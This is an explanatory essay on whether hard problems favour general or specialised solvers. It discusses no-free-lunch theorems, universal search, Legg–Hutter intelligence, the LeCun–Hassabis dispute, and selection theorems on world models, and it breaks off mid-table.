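# Whether Hard Problems Require General Intelligence or Specialised Solutions Do as Well

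## What the claim says and how it can be tested

General intelligence is the ability to reach goals across many different tasks, including tasks the system was not built or trained for. A specialised solution performs well on one narrow class of tasks and poorly or not at all outside it. Humans are the usual example of general intelligence, and a program that can only play chess is a typical specialised solution. Many arguments about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) assume that the best solution to a sufficiently hard problem is a generally intelligent one, and therefore that strong enough selection or training on hard problems will tend to produce general intelligence. The opposing view is that specialised solutions do as well on most hard problems, and that processes that produce solutions by favouring better performers, such as natural selection and training runs, will mostly find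 specialised ones.

The disagreement matters for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Suppose a company trains a neural network only to design drugs. If drug design at the highest level takes general intelligence, the company may get a system that can also plan, persuade and write software, even though nobody wanted those abilities. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) describes a related worry, that training could produce a system that runs its own powerful optimisation procedure without its programmers intending it. The paper suggests keeping each system's training tasks narrow and using many separate AI services to do the work of one general system, an arrangement Eric Drexler has worked out in detail. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues for stopping short of artificial general intelligence (AGI)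 and building controllable tools instead. These plans depend on specialised solutions being good enough for the hard tasks people most want done.

The claim also depends on what "hard" means. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines a difficult problem as one whose simplest good solution is complex. By this definition, a complex environment is still easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. But a complex solution need not be a general one. A huge library of chess openings is complex, yet useless for anything but chess. So the claim must be that past some level of difficulty, complex but specialised solutions are no longer enough.

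### Measuring generality

The simplest measure of generality is breadth, the range of tasks a system can do. Morris and colleagues proposed a table, reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), that classifies systems by breadth and by performance relative to humans. It places the chess engine Stockfish, the game-playing system AlphaZero and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold together as superhuman on narrow tasks. The table is useful because it separates skill from generality, but a list of tasks does not show how a system came to do them. Engineers could bundle a thousand separate programs, and the bundle would be broad but unable to do any new task.

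In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its built-in knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks, within a stated scope and taking into account how much those tasks differ from what it has already met. He does not equate intelligence with skill because developers can produce skill without producing much ability to generalise. With unlimited training data, Chollet argues, a table that stores game situations with a good action for each, and treats any new situation like the nearest stored one, could "solve" any video game while hardly generalising at all. He therefore wants tests made of tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen, and he proposed a set of abstract grid puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, as a start. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), this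 approach risks defining general intelligence so narrowly that the benchmark measures aptitude for one kind of puzzle, while definitions based on performance risk being so loose that existing systems pass trivially.

Legg and Hutter measure intelligence by adding up the rewards an agent can expect in every computable environment, with simpler environments counting for more. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ranks very low on this measure. A crude learner that only keeps statistics on which actions were rewarded after which observations ranks higher, because it benefits from simple regularities in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis, to motivate the weighting, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that appeal.

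The measures can give conflicting results even for people. Legg and Hutter suspect that humans might not score especially high, since much of the brain is set up to process signals from human sense organs. Chollet also regards human intelligence as specialised. He notes that people are good at finding the shortest tour through a small number of points on a plane, but do worse than one of the simplest known rules of thumb at finding the longest tour. He concludes that generality comes in degrees and only makes sense relative to a scope, which he takes to be the range of human tasks.

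Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, told Filan in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* that a system in a narrow domain can get by on memorised heuristics, whereas a wide range of environments, scarce data or long time horizons call for an ability to do more with less. The claim about hard problems concerns this ability, which a large stock of prepared skills does not by itself provide.

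Specialisation also comes in degrees. AlphaGo mastered the board game Go but could not transfer that skill to any other game. Its successor AlphaZero plays Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), yet *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) still classes it as narrow. That seems right, because AlphaZero, though less specialised than AlphaGo, is far more specialised than a person who plays all three games badly but can also drive and cook.

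### Optimality, necessity and reachability

Chess was once the standard example of a task thought to require general intelligence. In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell listed the abilities that human players use, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, and, as Chollet recounts, people assumed that a program would need them too. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter speculated that programs able to beat anyone would not be exclusively chess programs but "programs of general intelligence". The computer scientist Davis recalled this prediction in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, after Kasparov had won a match against Deep Blue. Deep Blue could already beat almost anyone by then, but it could not have answered whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

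Hofstadter's prediction mixes claims that need different evidence. The *necessity reading* is that no specialised solution reaches a stated level of performance on a hard problem. This is false for chess if the level is beating the best humans. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) notes that many top engines are widely accepted to be superhuman, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists Go, shogi and protein structure prediction as further tasks on which AI systems have convincingly outperformed people. A single counterexample refutes a necessity claim, but only for that task at that level, so the record in chess does not automatically carry over to a different task such as running a company for a year.

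The *optimality reading* is that the best possible solution to a hard problem is generally intelligent. Deep Blue's victory does not refute this, because the best human player is not the best possible player. A general reasoner with the same hardware and time per move might beat every specialised engine, for instance by noticing what kind of opponent it faced, and no match between an engine and a human could rule that out.

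The optimality reading is interesting only if resources are limited. Without a limit, it fails for chess and any other finite game with fixed rules and no hidden information, because a table listing the right move for every legal position would play perfectly with no intelligence at all. No one could build that table for chess because it would have far too many entries, so the serious question is what works best when memory, time and training are all scarce.

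The *reachability reading* is that selection on a hard problem will in practice produce general intelligence. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* gives reachability a fairly exact meaning. Most training methods improve a system in small steps, so they can reach an excellent design only through a series of designs whose performance rises more or less steadily. General intelligence could therefore be the best solution to a problem, yet training might never find it if the designs around it perform poorly.

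Chollet doubts that there is a clear path from the specific to the general. He argues that once the objective is fixed, the search for a solution takes whatever shortcuts are available, whether gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment by which neural networks learn) or a team of engineers is searching. However, training on a specific task might still produce a more general solution. Listing every turn through one long maze takes a long description, while a procedure for solving any maze is short, so a training process that favours short descriptions might find the general procedure even if it only ever used one maze. This is a good reason to expect more generality than the task requires, but the general procedure in this example still applies only to mazes.

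Most worries and hopes about AI depend on only one or two of these readings. The fear that general intelligence will appear without anyone aiming for it is justified only if the reachability reading is true. The hope for powerful narrow systems is justified only if the necessity reading is false for the tasks people care about, at the level of performance they want. Both could be justified if a specialised solution exists but ordinary training tends to find a general one anyway. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* observes a clear trend towards generalist systems in AI development. This trend settles little here, because developers have been aiming for generality and training on broad data, not getting generality as a by-product of one hard task.

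### The solver and whatever produced it

When a person plays excellent chess, we can safely infer general intelligence, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have learned it. Chollet argues that this inference fails for a machine that acquired its skill in some other way. Engineers used their general intelligence to build Deep Blue, for example. In Chollet's terms, an "intelligent system" generates a "skill program", which can be a fixed product with none of its maker's flexibility.

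The same separation between solver and producer applies where no engineer is involved. An ant finding its way home solves a hard navigation problem with abilities that are good for little else. Natural selection, which produced the ant, also produced eyes, wings, immune systems and the human brain. Measured by breadth, the producer is extraordinarily general, while the solver is narrow. AlphaZero is a milder case, since DeepMind used one training method for all three games but trained a separate network for each. The claim that a hard problem "took general intelligence" could be about the solver or the producer, and for Deep Blue it is true only of the producer. For alignment, the solver usually matters more because people use it. The producer becomes the concern if it is itself an AI system that makes narrow tools on request.

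What decides how much of the work falls to the solver? *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* offers a toy model. It measures optimisation in bits, where one bit of work halves the set of remaining candidates. Let P be the total work that the training process can do, and let N be the number of different situations the trained system will meet, each requiring its own policy. Let x be the work that the trained system does for itself on the spot, and f(x) the training work it takes to produce a system capable of that. The work that bears on any one situation is then

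(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Training has to spread its fine-tuning over all N situations, whereas the solver can put its whole effort into the one it faces. If f rises smoothly and ever more steeply, the sum is largest where f′(x) = N, so training should keep strengthening the solver's own optimisation until one more bit of it takes N bits of training. Building a solver that works out its own responses is therefore better than supplying ready-made ones only when there are a great many situations.

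The model assumes that no two situations share any part of their solution, which is seldom true, and the paper acknowledges how much it simplifies. Its conclusion also doesn't establish the claim about hard problems, because a system can work things out on the spot without having general intelligence. Chess engines, for example, search through possible moves during play but are still narrow.

### When the environment changes

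The rules of chess stay the same, which probably explains much of the success of chess engines. Environmental change here means a shift in which action is best. It can happen on two timescales, which make different demands.

Selection can respond to changes that happen between generations. If winters grow colder over many thousands of years, natural selection can make each generation's fur slightly thicker without any individual animal having to learn anything. Similarly, developers can retrain an AI system when conditions change between deployments. But as Chollet points out, natural selection can encode in genes only those features of the world that stay stable for long enough.

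Change within a lifetime comes too late for that. An animal whose food source dries up in midsummer, or an AI system whose opponent switches tactics in the middle of a game, must already have either plasticity, the capacity to change its behaviour in response to conditions (learning is one kind), or a fixed rule that happens to cover the new case. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, shows how a fixed policy can fail against new opponents even when the game stays the same. Chollet reports that it trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but that after OpenAI opened it to the public, players below champion level needed only days to find strategies that reliably beat it.

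Change does not always favour learners. *Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) combined mathematical analysis with training runs in which networks with memory could learn how to learn. Training produced either a learning procedure or a hard-coded response, depending on how uncertain the environment was, how complex the task was and how long the agent lived. Fixed behaviour was best for the stable features of the environment. It was also best in some cases where adapting would have brought large benefits, because the agent could not have learned in time to use the knowledge. A harder task can therefore make fixed behaviour the better option. Even an animal that does learn may learn only one kind of thing, such as the route back to its nest.

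### What each kind of evidence can show

A theorem applies to every agent that satisfies its assumptions, including agents that nobody has built. Only an argument of that kind could prove that the best solution to a problem must be general, or that no specialised solution exists. The drawback is that the assumptions often include unlimited computation or an average over every conceivable problem. Ngo told Filan that reasoning about practical systems from the limit of perfect rationality resembles designing a train by asking what happens near the speed of light. He also thought that many machine-learning researchers make the opposite mistake and underestimate the pressure of optimisation. Mathematical models of particular cases rest on narrower assumptions and support narrower conclusions, typically a condition under which learning is advantageous.

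Experiments are the most direct test of reachability. A researcher can set how fast the environment changes, hold everything else constant, and see what selection or training produces. A positive result shows that the conditions were sufficient, but a negative one is harder to interpret, because general intelligence that fails to appear in a few hundred generations of flies or in a small network might appear in a longer run or a larger network.

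Observation is strongest against the necessity reading, because a single narrow animal or program that solves a hard problem would refute it. Comparisons across species are weaker evidence, because animals from variable habitats also differ in diet, lifespan and social life. Human evolution is the hardest evidence to interpret. It shows that a selection process produced general intelligence at least once, but not how likely that was, because any species able to ask the question would find the same thing in its own ancestry, however rare the event.

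## Theorems about solving every possible problem

The best-known mathematical argument against general problem-solvers is the no-free-lunch theorem. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved it for search problems in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. Each problem is a function that assigns a value to each of a finite number of points, and the solver looks for the point with the best value. A search algorithm evaluates a point, then uses all its results so far to pick a new one. Its score depends only on the values it has found after a given number of evaluations.

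Wolpert and Macready showed that all search algorithms have exactly the same average performance over all possible functions. Hill climbing, which moves to better neighbouring points, is therefore no better on average at finding a maximum than hill descending, which moves to worse ones, or than picking points at random.

This is easy to check in a small case, where a function assigns 0 or 1 to each of three points and a search is measured by how many evaluations it needs to find a 1. There are eight such functions, and seven of them contain at least one 1.

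| Values at points 1, 2, 3 | Evaluations in order 1, 2, 3 | Evaluations in order 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 11 |

Every order, including these two, needs 11/7 evaluations on average (about 1.57). Reacting to earlier results can't help, because they are all 0s until the search finds a 1. In larger problems there is more to react to, but reacting still doesn't help on average, because for every function in which a certain run of values is followed by a high one, there is another in which the same run is followed by a low one.

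Suppose that only the first two functions in the table can occur. Searching in the order 3, 2, 1 then finds a 1 on the first evaluation, while the order 1, 2, 3 takes 2.5 evaluations on average. The order 3, 2, 1 loses all of this advantage on the other five functions, where it needs 9 evaluations in total and the order 1, 2, 3 needs 6. Wolpert and Macready say that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the probability distribution over the problems it faces.

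Over the set of all problems, specialised and general algorithms do equally well, and neither beats blind guessing, although people often cite the theorem in favour of specialised solutions. An algorithm has an advantage only when some problems are more likely than others and it suits the likely ones. That algorithm can be a general one. For example, starting at point 3 is the best possible policy for all four functions that have a 1 there, so a specialist for just one of the four could not improve on it.

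Wolpert and Macready also proved a version for problems that change during the search. Some rule turns the current function into a different one before each new evaluation, and all algorithms again perform equally well when averaged over all possible rules. An algorithm that does better under some kinds of change must do worse under others, so a changing environment does not in itself favour adaptable solvers, although people often argue that it does. An algorithm can gain an advantage if the pattern of change is known. For example, if the whole landscape shifts one step to the right between evaluations, a searcher that steps right with it keeps seeing the same value, so it can hold on to a good value once it has found one.

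### Why the theorem hardly applies to structured worlds

An average over all functions is mostly an average over noise. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed in 2001 that search methods also tie over a smaller set of equally likely functions exactly when the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed if shuffling the values of any of its functions among the points always gives a function in the set. The pair (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) is not closed, because the first function can be shuffled into (1, 0, 0), which is not in the pair. The three functions with exactly one 1 do form a closed set, and every search order needs two evaluations on average to find the 1.

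Few sets of functions are closed. Igel and Toussaint (2003) derived a formula for the number of closed sets in *On classes of functions for which No Free Lunch results hold*. In the three-point example, the functions fall into four groups according to how many 1s they contain. A closed set must include all or none of each group, so 15 of the 255 non-empty sets are closed. With eight points, the fraction is about 10^−74.

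This count doesn't settle whether the sets of functions people care about are closed, because nobody gets their problems by drawing a set at random. Igel and Toussaint acknowledged this and gave a second argument that these sets are usually not closed. In most practical problems, some points are neighbours, and the value can change only so much from one neighbour to the next. A small change to a wing's shape, for example, rarely turns the best aircraft into the worst. Some shuffling of the values will put the highest and lowest side by side and break this limit, so a set of functions that all respect it is not closed. A set is also not closed if all its functions have fewer local minima (points lower than all their neighbours) than the maximum possible.

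Igel and Toussaint's later paper, *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, dropped the assumption that all functions in the set are equally likely. Algorithms then tie on average only if every function has the same probability as each of its shuffled versions. A distribution chosen at random meets this condition with probability zero. Many real algorithms also revisit points, and *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that revisiting breaks the condition too.

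Igel and Toussaint point out, however, that failing the condition guarantees only that some algorithms differ on some measure of performance, possibly by very little. They call this a "free appetizer". Droste, Jansen and Wegener (2002) proved an "almost no free lunch" theorem: for any function that a search method handles efficiently, one can construct many related functions on which the same method does badly. Structure in the world therefore allows a broad solver to beat guessing, but the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't show whether one broad solver can match a specialist on each real problem.

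### Universal search

Some theorems favour general solvers. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a procedure, now called universal search, for any problem whose solutions a computer can check, such as finding the factors of a large number. It runs all possible programs side by side and checks whatever they output. A program that is l bits long gets a 2^(−l) share of the running time, so short programs get far more time than long ones. If some program of length l solves the problem in t steps, including the time to check the answer, universal search solves it in roughly 2^l × t steps.

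The factor 2^l depends on the length of the program, not on the size of the number to be factored. So if a fast specialised method for factoring exists, universal search is slower than that method by only a constant factor, even if the person who wrote the search knew nothing about factoring. On large enough numbers, universal search would even be faster than a specialised method whose running time grows more quickly than the fast method's.

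The constant is enormous. For a program of 30 bits, which is shorter than four characters of ordinary text, the factor is about a billion, so a job that takes the right program one second takes universal search about 34 years. For a program of 300 bits, the factor is more than 10^90. Levin's result therefore gives some support to the optimality reading, but only for problems so large that a constant factor no longer matters. Even for those problems the support is odd, because universal search isn't much like intelligence. It tries every possible program, and in its basic form, solving one problem doesn't make it any better at the next.

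Marcus Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002) removes most of the multiplying factor. His algorithm divides its time between searching through mathematical proofs for programs shown to solve the problem within a stated time limit, working out which of these programs has the lowest limit for the given input, and running that program. The total time is at most five times the limit of any such program, plus a term for computing the limit and a constant that doesn't depend on the input. But that constant covers the search through proofs, which grows exponentially with the length of the proof, so the algorithm is no more practical than Levin's. It also can't use specialised programs that work well but that no one can prove correct, which include most trained neural networks.

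These results are consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems. Levin's procedure does well when a good solver has a short program, and Hutter's also needs a short proof that the solver works. Most of the functions that the no-free-lunch theorems average over have no short description.

### The Legg–Hutter measure and its reference language

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence turns this preference for short programs into a definition. The score of an agent π is

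Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight. Shuffling a simple function usually makes it more complex and so reduces its weight. The condition for a tie therefore fails, and some agents really do score higher than others. The highest score belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter defined, which weighs up every program that could be producing its experience. No computer can run AIXI, because the calculation never finishes.

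The length of the shortest program, K, depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes K by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Jan Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the choice of language can greatly change an agent's score, although theorists usually treat the constant as harmless. For any computable policy, including one that repeats a single action forever, there is a language in which that policy scores almost as high as any agent can. A version of AIXI that relies on an unsuitable language can score close to the minimum when the measure uses a different one.

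"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that every policy is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in some. This is because for any behaviour, however stupid, some environment rewards exactly that behaviour.

The languages in Leike and Hutter's proofs are probably contrived, and under any sensible language a flexible learner would probably score higher than a machine that keeps pressing one button. But the theory doesn't define "sensible". Someone must decide which environments matter more before calling one agent more general than another, much as someone had to say which problems were likely before Wolpert and Macready's algorithms could be ranked.

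### How complex a general predictor must be

If a short program could be generally intelligent in practice, selection or training might find it fairly easily. Shane Legg's *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) gives a reason to doubt that such a program exists. Legg considers predictors that see the beginning of a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right.

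For any computable predictor, the proof constructs a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong. Each term is the opposite of what the predictor guesses from the terms before it. A program that generates this sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a few fixed instructions, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that can learn *every* sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of about n or more. Legg also showed that predictors of roughly this complexity exist. However, once n is large enough, a given formal system of mathematics cannot prove, for any particular predictor, that it can learn all these sequences.

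The word "every" matters as much here as in the no-free-lunch theorem. A very short program that looks for repeating blocks can learn a sequence far more complex than itself, such as a million random digits repeated endlessly. But no short program can learn all the simpler sequences as well. The sequence that defeats a given program is also unusual and seems unlikely to occur in nature. An opponent could produce it by studying the program and doing the opposite of what it predicts. Dota 2 players did something similar when they learned to beat OpenAI Five, whose policy was fixed.

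*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, an exploratory forum post, asks whether a single method can work efficiently across real-world problems, or whether a general intelligence is an ensemble that selects or generates many narrow methods and combines them. It calls the first kind of intelligence "compact", meaning roughly "not made of parts". The post leans towards the ensemble view, mainly because of the human brain. Damage to one region can leave people unable to tell faces apart while they still recognise objects, which suggests that even vision relies on several narrow mechanisms. The post also mentions, as evidence for the other side, that the visual cortex of people born blind takes on other work, such as reading braille.

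Legg's theorem doesn't decide this question, because a program's length doesn't determine whether it is made of specialised parts. Universal search is a very short program, but it relies on whichever narrow program happens to solve the problem. A long program need not consist of separable parts. The theorem does make it unlikely that anyone will find a short, practical formula for predicting everything.

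The author also suggests that the more exploitable structure the world has, the more compact general intelligence will be. A commenter objected with the example of a flat plain with a hundred tall, sharp spikes, which has plenty of structure to exploit, but where a solver has to find each spike and deal with it separately. The same commenter pointed out that an ensemble can be either a fixed stock of special-purpose methods or a system that makes new ones when it needs them. This distinction seems more important than compactness. Unlike a fixed stock, a system that can make new methods can handle tasks nobody prepared it for, so it can be generally intelligent however many parts it has.

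### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

These theorems came up in a public argument in December 2025 between Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that humans only seem general to themselves. His example was chess, which he argued people play badly compared with machines because they lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

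Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that, because of the no free lunch theorem, any practical finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it is learning. But he described human brains and foundation models (large networks trained on broad data) as approximate Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can run any program. He said the architecture of such a general system can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also thought it remarkable that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all.

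LeCun and his co-authors responded in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues). They doubt that the brain is even approximately equivalent to a Turing machine. Even if it is, they argue, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions.

Both arguments prove too much. Any cheap computer can run any program if someone keeps adding memory, but the right program still has to come from somewhere, and Levin's factor of 2^l shows how much computation it takes to find one by blind search. The counting argument is true of every finite system. There are 2^1024 ways to assign a yes or no answer to each combination of ten yes-or-no inputs, but fewer than 2^1000 programs shorter than 1,000 bits, so those programs can compute fewer than one in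 16 million of these functions. Almost all the rest are arbitrary tables of answers that nobody will ever need. An ant and a physicist can each handle only a tiny fraction of all functions, and the difference between them lies entirely within the small share that have some structure.

Hassabis's remark about inventing chess is more relevant, because chess is a structured task that people created and learned even though they did not evolve to play it. LeCun would presumably reply that they learned it badly. Goldfeder and colleagues say much the same of the former world champion Magnus Carlsen, whom they consider good at chess only by human standards. But this criticism is about how well people perform, so it is compatible with Hassabis's claim, which is about how many different things they can take up.

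### Whether the resource argument follows from no free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues use the no-free-lunch theorem to reject any definition of artificial general intelligence that covers all computable tasks. They then restate the point in terms of energy. If a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, the amount for each task approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a finite set of tasks should do better.

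This is a new argument, though, and does not follow from the theorem. Wolpert and Macready state that their results do not cover measures such as running time, and that their analysis leaves out the machine that runs the search. Their framework does not penalise an algorithm for being large or slow, or count the energy it uses, so the theorem cannot support a conclusion about finite energy.

The three-point example shows that the argument needs a further assumption. Suppose one task is the function (0, 0, 1) and another is (1, 0, 0). A specialist for either needs one evaluation. A single searcher that isn't told which task it faces needs at least 1.5 on average, because it must try one end before the other. If it is told, it needs only one evaluation on either task, and its only disadvantage is that it must store two rules instead of one. Breadth therefore reduces the performance of a solver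 that is told its task only if storage is scarce or the two rules interfere with each other.

Goldfeder and colleagues do offer separate support for these premises. They cite work on "negative transfer", in which training one network on several tasks harms its performance because the tasks compete for capacity or push its weights in conflicting directions. They note that some large models send each query to a specialised subset of their parameters, which they take as an acknowledgement of the problem. They borrow from biology the idea that a generalist organism carries traits for several environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them. They also point out that planning in general is intractable in the worst case, so a specialist that faces only a restricted class of problems may avoid the worst cases.

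These are sensible premises, but they make the argument depend on facts about particular tasks and systems. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves say that training on several tasks can improve performance when the tasks share structure. Sharing can even reverse the energy argument. Suppose that each of ten tasks takes 100 units of training, and that 90 of those units go to learning what all ten have in common. Ten separate specialists need 1,000 units, while one system that learns the common part once needs 190. Someone who wants only one of the tasks done should still train the specialist, which needs 100. Interference between the tasks would raise the general system's total above 190, by an amount that has to be measured.

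The step to infinitely many tasks also proves less than it appears to. Human tasks are finite in number, as the paper acknowledges, so the limit doesn't apply to an AI meant to match human breadth. It doesn't quite refute the Legg–Hutter measure either. The measure's weights have a finite sum, so some finite set of environments carries 99 per cent of the weight, and an agent could concentrate its energy there. That set is presumably far too large for any real agent to master, so Goldfeder and colleagues may well be right that a high score is infeasible, but the reason would be the set's size and difficulty rather than the infinite number of environments.

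The paper's conclusion is also milder than its title. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry would fold proteins as well as a specialist, "unless it internally recovers specialization", for instance through routing or dedicated submodels. This exception is large, because a system with specialised parts can still accept any task and would count as general by the usual measures of breadth.

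Their proposed goal for AI research, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, is a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills, and they say their definition is closest to Chollet's, except that they refuse to call it general. But such a system would be generally intelligent whatever they call it, because they recommend specialisation only in the skills it ends up with. The process that acquires those skills is about as general as the one Hassabis was defending.

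## Theorems about what a successful agent must contain

One can start with an agent that succeeds and work out what it must contain, rather than start with a set of problems and compare solvers, as the theorems about every possible problem do. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, calls such results selection theorems. In *Selection Theorems* (2021), he defines one as a theorem about the "agent type signatures" that a broad class of environments selects for. An agent's type signature is roughly a list of its parts, such as goals, a memory or a model of its surroundings, and how they fit together.

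Some selection theorems describe only the best strategies and don't mention selection. Wentworth gives the example of agents with internal state, whose choices may not fit any single scale of value. If a strategy isn't Pareto optimal across several such scales, another strategy does at least as well on all of them and better on at least one, so he expects selection to favour the other one, "all else equal". That condition can fail in many ways. For example, training may never find the better strategy, so a theorem about the best strategies bears on the optimality reading but doesn't show whether training can reach them.

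### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 the control theorists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a proof that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. If "model" had its everyday meaning here, controlling a system well would require some understanding of it.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the theorem proves much less. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that minimises the entropy (unpredictability) of its environment must have a deterministic policy, always responding to the same state in the same way. Conant and Ashby interpret this fixed list of responses as a model, even though the response may be the same for every state. For example, if the water level in a tank stays constant as long as a valve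 is shut, a brick holding the valve shut is a perfect regulator and therefore counts as a model of the tank. Entropy is also an odd measure of success, since a room stuck at five degrees is perfectly predictable but too cold.

A brick can do only one thing, so a theorem about successful agents can exclude it by requiring success under many conditions or at many goals. Recent results do this.

### Many distribution shifts require a causal model

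A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system is trained in and those it meets in use. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) represent these shifts as interventions, which are outside changes to a variable. An intervention can set the variable to a fixed value, move it by a fixed amount or change a yes to a no, and it may occur only with a certain probability. The agent makes one decision, knowing which intervention applies. Its regret is how far its expected payoff falls short of the best achievable.

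Richens and Everitt prove that for almost all decision problems of this kind, the optimal decisions under all such interventions determine a full causal model of whatever affects the payoff. The model specifies which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities. They prove this by finding the exact mixture of interventions at which the best decision changes.

Suppose an agent bets on whether there will be a storm, and storms have a probability of 0.2. An outside force will cause a storm with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone, so the total probability of a storm is q + (1 − q) × 0.2. As q rises, this passes one half at q = 0.375, where an optimal agent switches to betting on a storm. An observer who sees the switch at 0.375 can calculate that the original probability was 0.2.

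The observer can then repeat the test while someone holds a barometer's needle at "low". The agent should still change its bet at 0.375, because the needle doesn't cause storms. But if low air pressure raises the probability of a storm to 0.4, the agent should change its bet at about 0.17 when someone forces the pressure down. An agent that had learned only that low needles go with storms would bet wrongly when somebody pushed the needle, so it needs to know what causes storms to keep betting well.

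Real agents are rarely optimal, so Richens and Everitt also prove an approximate version. An agent with low regret still determines an approximate causal model, though the model may miss weak causal links. When the regret is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it. Conversely, they prove that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions under these shifts.

This theorem is the clearest theoretical support for the idea that coping with a changing environment requires understanding it. But its requirement is extreme, because the agent must handle every mixture of interventions on every relevant variable, including changes that may never happen. An animal that faces only summer and winter could do well with two fixed routines and a way to tell the seasons apart. The theorem also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as diagnosis or prediction,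 so it leaves out most of what people mean by acting in the world.

### Many goals in one environment require a predictive model

The later paper by Richens and colleagues does cover action. Its environment has a finite number of states and actions, and a fixed transition probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The agent sees the current state and can get from any state to any other.

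A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step, or eventually. Simple goals combine into sequences, and the *depth* of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. An either-or goal lets the agent choose among sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a robot must either repair a machine, which takes a series of actions that must all work, or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent has a failure rate of δ up to depth n if, on every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. A *world model* is a set of approximate transition probabilities, enough to predict the results of the agent's actions.

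Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can extract a world model from them. To estimate the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, the observer gives the agent an either-or goal:

- take action a first, then return to s and try a there ten times, reaching s′ at most k times;
- take a different action first, then make the same ten attempts, reaching s′ more than k times.

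The agent's first action shows which alternative it is pursuing. If the true probability is 0.3, the chance of at most two successes in ten is about 0.38, and the chance of more than two is about 0.62. A good agent therefore chooses the second alternative when k = 2. When k = 3, it chooses the first, because the chance of at most three successes is about 0.65. The observer raises k from zero, sees the agent switch at three, and estimates the probability as 0.3. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 would have to make the same choices, because in both cases the wrong alternative is less than two thirds as likely to succeed as the right one.

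More attempts give a finer estimate. Since n attempts make a goal of depth 2n + 1, deeper goals reveal more. For an agent with failure rate δ up to depth n, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition probability of 0.5 this gives the following limits.

| Goal depth | Largest error, failure rate 0.1 | Largest error, failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | no limit below 1 |
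| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

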